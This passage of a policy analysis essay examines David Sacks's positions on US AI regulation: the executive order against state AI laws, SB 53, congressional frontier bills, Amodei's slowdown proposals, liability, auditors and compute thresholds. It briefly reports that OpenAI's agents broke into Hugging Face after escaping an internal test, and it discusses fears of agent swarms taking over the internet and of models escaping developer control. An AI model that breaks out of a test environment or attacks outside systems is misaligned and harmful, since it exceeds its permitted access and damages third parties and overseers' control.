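With Congress unwilling, the White House turned to an executive order. A draft leaked in November, and its critics noticed how much power it gave Sacks and how many agencies it excluded, according to *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws* (2025), an article carried by the Institute for Family Studies. Trump signed the final version on 11 December. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) described the order as "championed" by Sacks and the result of months of lobbying by companies including OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz.

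An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, but that law has to come from Congress or from an agency using authority Congress has granted. A president's order is an instruction to his own officials. Sacks's point about interstate commerce shows that Congress could pass a national AI law, but Congress hadn't passed one, and an executive order can't substitute for it. Courts sometimes strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce even when Congress hasn't legislated, but someone has to sue and win.

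The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), therefore told federal agencies to put pressure on the states. The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that force models to alter truthful outputs or companies to make unconstitutional disclosures. States on the list would lose some of their remaining federal broadband money, and other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was to explain when a state law that changes a model's truthful answers amounts to compulsory deception. Six sections gave Sacks a role, mostly by requiring agencies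 to consult him. He and the science adviser also had to draft a bill for Congress.

At the signing, Sacks said the administration would push back only on the most onerous rules, and said "kids safety, we're going to protect". The order lists exceptions for child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own purchase and use of AI, but they apply only to the law that Sacks was to draft. The order doesn't stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, so the only assurance against such a lawsuit was Sacks's statement.

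A case in Minnesota soon came close to testing Sacks's promise. The state had banned "nudify" technology, which uses AI to produce fake nude images of real people, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the ban. In August 2026, after Sacks had left the post, the Justice Department filed in support of xAI while a federal judge considered whether to suspend the law (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). The filing was a statement of interest, which the government uses to give its views in other people's lawsuits (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). The ban protects adults as well as children, so the filing didn't strictly break Sacks's promise, but the case was still an odd choice for an administration that said it would go after only the worst laws.

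### How the order could reach California's SB 53

SB 53, which Anthropic backed, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. Senator Scott Wiener, the law's sponsor, described it as a "trust, but verify" law in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

The Commerce Department would first have to name SB 53 as onerous. The order names only Colorado's law, as the law firm Baker Botts noted in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. But SB 53 is mostly about disclosure, so the order's clause on compelled disclosure could cover it. The department could then refer SB 53 to the task force, which would have to persuade a court.

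The task force could argue that SB 53 violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. That argument has some legal support, since a federal appeals court in 2024 blocked parts of another California law that required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. But courts are more tolerant when a state requires companies to disclose plain facts about a product, and a safety framework is probably closer to that than to an opinion about hate speech.

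An interstate commerce challenge looks weaker. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though most of the pork it affected came from other states. The task force could also claim that existing federal rules override SB 53, but no federal disclosure standard existed for the law to conflict with. The order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider creating one. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI*, the commission has no authority to set one for AI companies, and the Commerce Department probably can't put conditions on the broadband money without Congress.

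The process stalled long before any of these questions mattered for SB 53. The Justice Department created its task force on 9 January 2026. The Commerce list and the FTC's guidance were due on 11 March, but neither had appeared more than a month later, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). In June the list was still missing, and only the Justice Department had met its deadline, according to WLF (2026), a legal foundation's blog. The missing list also held up the broadband penalty, which depended on it, and the communications commission's deadline, which ran from its publication. The task force could sue without waiting, but SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and was still in force in December.

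The order named only one target, Colorado. In July, a new federal proposal singled out the state again, although it had repealed its law by then, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

The threats had some effect. Virginia's legislators held back on AI bills in 2026 partly because they feared losing broadband money, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Even so, 29 states had enacted AI laws by the middle of the year. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) concluded that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing laws but had not dramatically cut the number of laws.

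### The legislative framework of March 2026

On 20 March 2026, six days before Sacks announced his exit, the White House released the recommendations that the order had asked him and the science adviser to write. Unlike the moratorium, they proposed some federal rules alongside preemption. Sacks had promised to cover the "four Cs" of child safety, communities, creators and censorship. On child safety, for example, the recommendations called for age checks on AI platforms open to minors.

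States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, as well as control over zoning and their own use of AI. They would lose the power to regulate AI development, so SB 53 would almost certainly have been overridden. They also could not place an "undue burden" on people who use AI to do something that would be lawful without it.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* welcomed the plan because it followed the main lesson of 2025, that Congress would not override state laws without a national framework to replace them. An analysis in Just Security attacked the burden test, which depends on whether an activity was lawful before AI, because it would miss the ways AI changes the activity's dangers. A shop may lawfully set its own prices, for example, but competitors who feed private data into the same pricing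 software can end up coordinating at a speed and scale that antitrust law never anticipated. Offering emotional support is also lawful, but a chatbot that imitates a therapist can make people dependent on it.

### Opposition from both parties

Republican opposition came largely from people who wanted to keep their states' powers. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida correctly wrote that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action" (quoted in Infrastructure Brief's *Silicon Valley split on preemption drive*). Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas was also opposed. Spencer Cox of Utah asked for an alternative that would protect both children and competitiveness, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025).

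Populist conservatives distrusted the technology companies more than they feared a patchwork of state laws. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who was negotiating with Sacks and the rest of Trump's AI team, compared preemption to Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post. He blamed it for creating unaccountable monopolies. "If the four Cs aren't addressed," he said in South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs*, "there is no path to federal preemption." The framework adopted his four headings, so this group got at least part of what it wanted.

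MRC Free Speech America mentioned another fear on the right, that a future Democratic administration could take over a single federal standard and use it against conservatives. Sacks cannot easily dismiss this fear, because he has warned about centralized power himself and a single national rulebook lets whoever controls the federal government control all the rules at once.

Democrats and safety groups mostly objected that the order would leave the public unprotected. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York accused the White House of trying to "shield big corporations". In *Trump's AI executive order promises 'one rulebook'*, Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, called the "David Sacks-led" order a gift to "Silicon Valley oligarchs". The same report noted that lawmakers in both parties had made the central criticism that blocking state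 laws without a federal standard could leave companies largely unchecked.

Sacks answered that he was proposing a single national standard, not an "AI moratorium", and that states would keep their powers over child safety and local infrastructure. The order's text partly supports him, since it calls for such a standard and describes the action against states as temporary until one exists. But the summer 2025 proposal was a moratorium with no standard attached. Critics also saw the sequence as wrong, because the lawsuits and funding threats were to start before Congress had passed anything. His reply is most convincing for the March framework, mainly on children and consumers. On frontier safety, the framework would have removed states' power over development without putting an equivalent to SB 53 in its place.

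### Congress moves towards a federal floor

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried to supply the missing standard. Their draft Great American AI Act copied much of its frontier section from the state laws, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) showed. In return, it would have suspended for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

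This was close to the bargain Sacks had described, but it still drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it turned the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but thought its "sweeping preemption" would make it do more harm than good. The critics' objections therefore went beyond the lack of a federal standard. Many also wanted states to be able to respond when a federal law proved too weak or outdated, which matters more in a field that changes every few months.

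The Great American AI Act did not pass. On 23 July its sponsors introduced the part on frontier models separately as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November Trahan released a revised version that sets a federal minimum and lets states go further. Obernolte had not formally joined it by early December.

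Two other frontier bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, also leave stronger state laws in force. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

Preemption still has supporters in the Senate. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own bill after the November elections. Democrats won both chambers and take control in January 2027, but any bill will still need Trump's signature, as Parekh (2026) pointed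 out in *AI: Pacing 2.0*.

States are meanwhile adding to their AI laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028. California may go further. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026), a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom proposed emergency shutdown powers, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to work on its recommendations from January.

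These frontier laws differ but hardly contradict one another. A developer that publishes one thorough framework, reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor should be able to meet the main duties of all three. New York's and California's revenue thresholds also exempt start-ups. Sacks was right, however, that a few large states would set national policy, because a company that has its safety practices audited for Illinois will sell the same model in Texas.

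## Slowing down, liability and compute thresholds: his case against new rules for frontier models

While Congress and the states argued over who should regulate frontier models, the White House began to get involved in their release. In early June 2026, a little over two months after Sacks left the czar's post, Trump signed an order inviting AI companies to voluntarily show the federal government some of their most advanced models before releasing them more widely.

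Sacks agreed that some models were dangerous. In an interview reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he described Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon". But he warned against "an FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He put America's lead over China at six to nine months, so waiting a few months for approval could use up most of it. He compared AI to climate change, saying people cite both as supposed catastrophes to justify government intervention on thin evidence, though he said he was open to evidence of a real problem.

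Amodei thought the order was too weak. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

In practice, the government did more than receive models that companies chose to share. Kahn reported that in June the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) wrote in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then controlled access to OpenAI's. The accounts differ on how many customers lost access, but in both, officials decided who could use a finished commercial product, which amounted to an approval requirement for a few weeks. The requirement does not seem to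 have become permanent, since the accord AI companies signed at the White House in September was voluntary again.

This kind of informal control should worry Sacks more than a statute would. He complained that the SEC under Biden punished crypto companies without telling them the rules, and an AI company that has to guess what will satisfy officials is in much the same position.

### The September exchange

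By then some of the pressure to slow down was coming from the labs. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in August, according to Kahn. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and that some of his researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier".

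Amodei took up the petition's phrase on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

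1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

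He argued, without proposing to halt training, that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea by that night, according to Parekh, although Nvidia's Huang had opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

Sacks also replied that night, according to Constantin's *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). He said that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so if they think it is moving too fast, they can slow it down without anyone's permission. The easiest way to avoid building superintelligence, he told them, is "for you to agree not to build it". He said they should stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop demanding an approval process that would replace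 product liability, a maker's legal duty to pay for harm caused by a defective product. Two days later he told Bloomberg that making a safe product was a basic obligation and that the companies seemed to be bargaining over it, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. He also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

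Other Republicans took the same position that weekend. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, noted that House Speaker Mike Johnson placed responsibility for safety on the companies and that Kevin Hassett said the administration wanted the private sector to run any slowdown. Governor Cox of Utah also ruled out a moratorium, but he wanted the federal government to play "a much bigger role".

### Can one lab slow down alone?

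OpenAI's pause shows that a leading lab can stop some of its training without a law or a deal, but it lasted only two weeks and followed an embarrassing accident. A year-long slowdown is much harder to sustain alone, because labs face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs would both rather slow down together than race. If only one slows down, it loses customers and researchers to its rival, which takes the lead. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a leading AI company that expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner", a condition that is hard to meet when each lab has a reason to keep racing.

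Sacks implicitly concedes some of this by telling the companies to "agree". An agreement between competitors to develop their products more slowly is the sort of conduct antitrust law exists to stop. He can't consistently tell them to make one and also call antitrust a pretext, unless he thinks such an agreement would plainly be legal. Lawfare's author thinks the law is uncertain enough to discourage labs from cooperating on safety.

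His worry about a cartel is still a good one. Sacks calls the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. If two market leaders agree to delay their next models, they save billions in training costs and can keep selling their current ones, while customers wait longer for better products. An exemption drafted for safety talks could easily protect talks about prices or release dates too.

Amodei's request was narrower than a general waiver, however. In the sentence quoted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), he said it would help for the government to "mediate or at least enable these discussions". A second Lawfare article proposes a middle course, in which the Justice Department and the FTC would issue guidance placing good-faith safety research under the "rule of reason". Under that rule, courts weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against the harm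 to competition, whereas they condemn agreements that are illegal per se without considering any benefits. The guidance would need no new law, and companies that used safety as a cover for fixing prices would still be liable. But it would not clearly protect a joint slowdown, which restricts output much more directly than shared research does.

China is the harder problem for Amodei. He wants a slowdown of a year or two, but Sacks estimates the American lead at six to nine months. Slowing down for that long at home would give the lead away unless China slowed down too or export controls held it back. Amodei favours both negotiation and tighter chip controls. Some people who fear AI far more than Sacks does also doubt that a domestic slowdown is enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years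 of slowdown, longer than the American lead, and so probably requires a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time for a deal, whereas Sacks sees the short lead as a reason not to slow down.

### What liability can and can't deter

Sacks's alternative to approval is the threat of lawsuits. He said he agreed with Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden and had posted that AI companies could face civil or even criminal cases if they released unsafe technology. Liability has advantages over an agency. Nobody has to wait for a permit, and regulators don't have to guess in advance which models are dangerous. Companies also pay in proportion to the harm they do, whereas an audit costs a small company nearly as much as a large one.

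Approval can also displace liability, as Sacks fears. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of a medical device bars many state-law claims by patients injured by the device. A frontier lab might welcome an approval agency if approval gave it similar protection from lawsuits.

Amodei has since rejected them. In a second essay on 30 November, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he wrote that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from being sued, and that the country needs regulation "in addition to" existing product liability rules, so the disagreement is about whether liability is enough.

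Liability is not enough to deter very large harms. A company can't pay out more than it has, so it has little financial reason to guard against losses beyond that point. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and its maker could pay $100 billion before going bankrupt. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company's expected bill is only $1 billion. It would refuse to spend $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent more damage than it cost. These figures are illustrative, but Amodei's fear of "hundreds of billions" puts them in a realistic range. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Kahn, and much of that value would vanish after a disaster. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but it would also be a new rule. Criminal prosecution, which Khan mentioned, might deter executives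 more than damages do, since a bankrupt company's managers can still go to prison.

Another difficulty is that American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. Product liability law developed around physical goods. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over defects in its app, but not over the ideas or expression in it, and a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. Product liability is also mostly state law, so Sacks is relying on the courts of fifty states even though he has argued that fifty sets of state statutes would be unworkable. And product liability concerns what a company sells. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test, so Hugging Face would probably have to rely on ordinary negligence or computer crime law.

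Constantin points out that Europe has made the choice Sacks recommends. From 9 December 2026, EU rules will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability. An injured person will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. This goes further than American law. But the rules compensate individuals for injury, damage to private property and lost personal data, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not claim under them. The EU also keeps its AI Act, which imposes safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models, so its combination of liability and regulation is closer to Amodei's position than to Sacks's.

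### Independent auditors

Sacks did accept some regulation. According to ifeng, he told Bloomberg that the country should have transparency and audit standards, and called them a "good idea" as long as the auditors were independent of every AI company. This was a change from November 2025, when he treated requirements to report to the government as the first step towards compulsory approval.

His doubts centre on METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that Amodei named as a suitable outside evaluator. Sacks called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Erick Erickson, a columnist at The Patriot Post, supported him by listing early Anthropic investors who also fund AI safety groups. Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's Claude had written nearly all of the column, which doesn't affect the argument. The overlap among donors is a fair reason to ask for disclosure, but the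 column gives no example of METR evaluating Anthropic leniently.

Critics on the other side also doubt the plan. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties, and that evaluators invited in by a company have no such backing. He also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

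Sacks's condition that auditors be independent requires someone to define independence and remove auditors who don't meet the definition, a problem he hasn't addressed. After the Enron scandal raised the same problem in accounting, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. A similar board for AI would be a regulator, though it could be small and wouldn't need to approve any models.

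### Anthropic's draft bill and the 10^25 line

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) summarised. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine frontier labs and their models. Labs could pay the evaluators if this didn't compromise their independence. An evaluator who found a catastrophic risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model's release. The model would have to be able to cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

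This differs from the FDA model that Sacks warned about, in which a drug company must wait for the agency's approval. Under the draft, the government would have to persuade a judge to block a release. The standard would also be public, an improvement on the episode in June.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) later asked for more, outlining a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit goes well beyond anything Sacks has accepted. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) wrote that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some in Congress want even stricter rules. TechSpot reported that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence, with prison terms of up to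 20 years for developers who ignore the rules.

Sacks's most specific objection concerns which companies Anthropic's draft bill would cover. The bill sets a compute threshold, so its rules would apply to any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

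A common rule of thumb estimates how much computing a model needs:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, which is below the threshold, while training one with 400 billion parameters on the same text exceeds it at about 3.6 × 10^25.

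Meta released a model of about that larger size in July 2024, and anyone could download it. Today's leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOPs, about 100 times the draft's threshold, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) explained after Sacks renewed the objection on 30 November. A rough cost calculation helps his case. If one advanced chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 FLOPs costs about $14 million. A well-funded start-up can afford that, and a run at the frontier would cost 100 times as much. California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at ten times the draft's.

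Anthropic could reply that a model's danger doesn't depend on how far it trails the leaders. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon stays dangerous after better models appear, and improved methods keep raising what developers can get from 10^25 FLOPs. That is a reason not to raise the threshold automatically whenever the frontier moves. But the public has had models above the threshold for more than two years, and many of them plainly can't cause a billion-dollar catastrophe, so the number looks too low for a law about the frontier.

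An exemption for smaller companies would address most of Sacks's objection. Amodei says Anthropic's proposals often include one, but none appears in TechSpot's summary of the draft. Anthropic's spokesperson defended the bill as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and said it followed a framework the company had promoted since June. That defense doesn't address Sacks's point about the threshold. But an exemption would be simple to add, so his objection is a better reason to amend the bill than to reject it.

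### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration gave its own answer on 4 October, when Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the FTC, and its members include Sacks, the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). It must report on AI's risks and opportunities and determine the federal government's responsibilities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

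The week before, AI executives had signed a voluntary accord at the White House that would effectively leave the companies to police themselves, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. This is close to what Sacks had asked for in September: no approval agency, and the main responsibility on the labs. But Amodei wrote that the accord also advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and by late November Anthropic had begun working with some. Sacks's objection to auditors with ties to the labs therefore applies to a policy his own side has endorsed. Having an intelligence chief coordinate federal policy on the most capable models is also in some tension with his fear of an alliance between corporate and state power.
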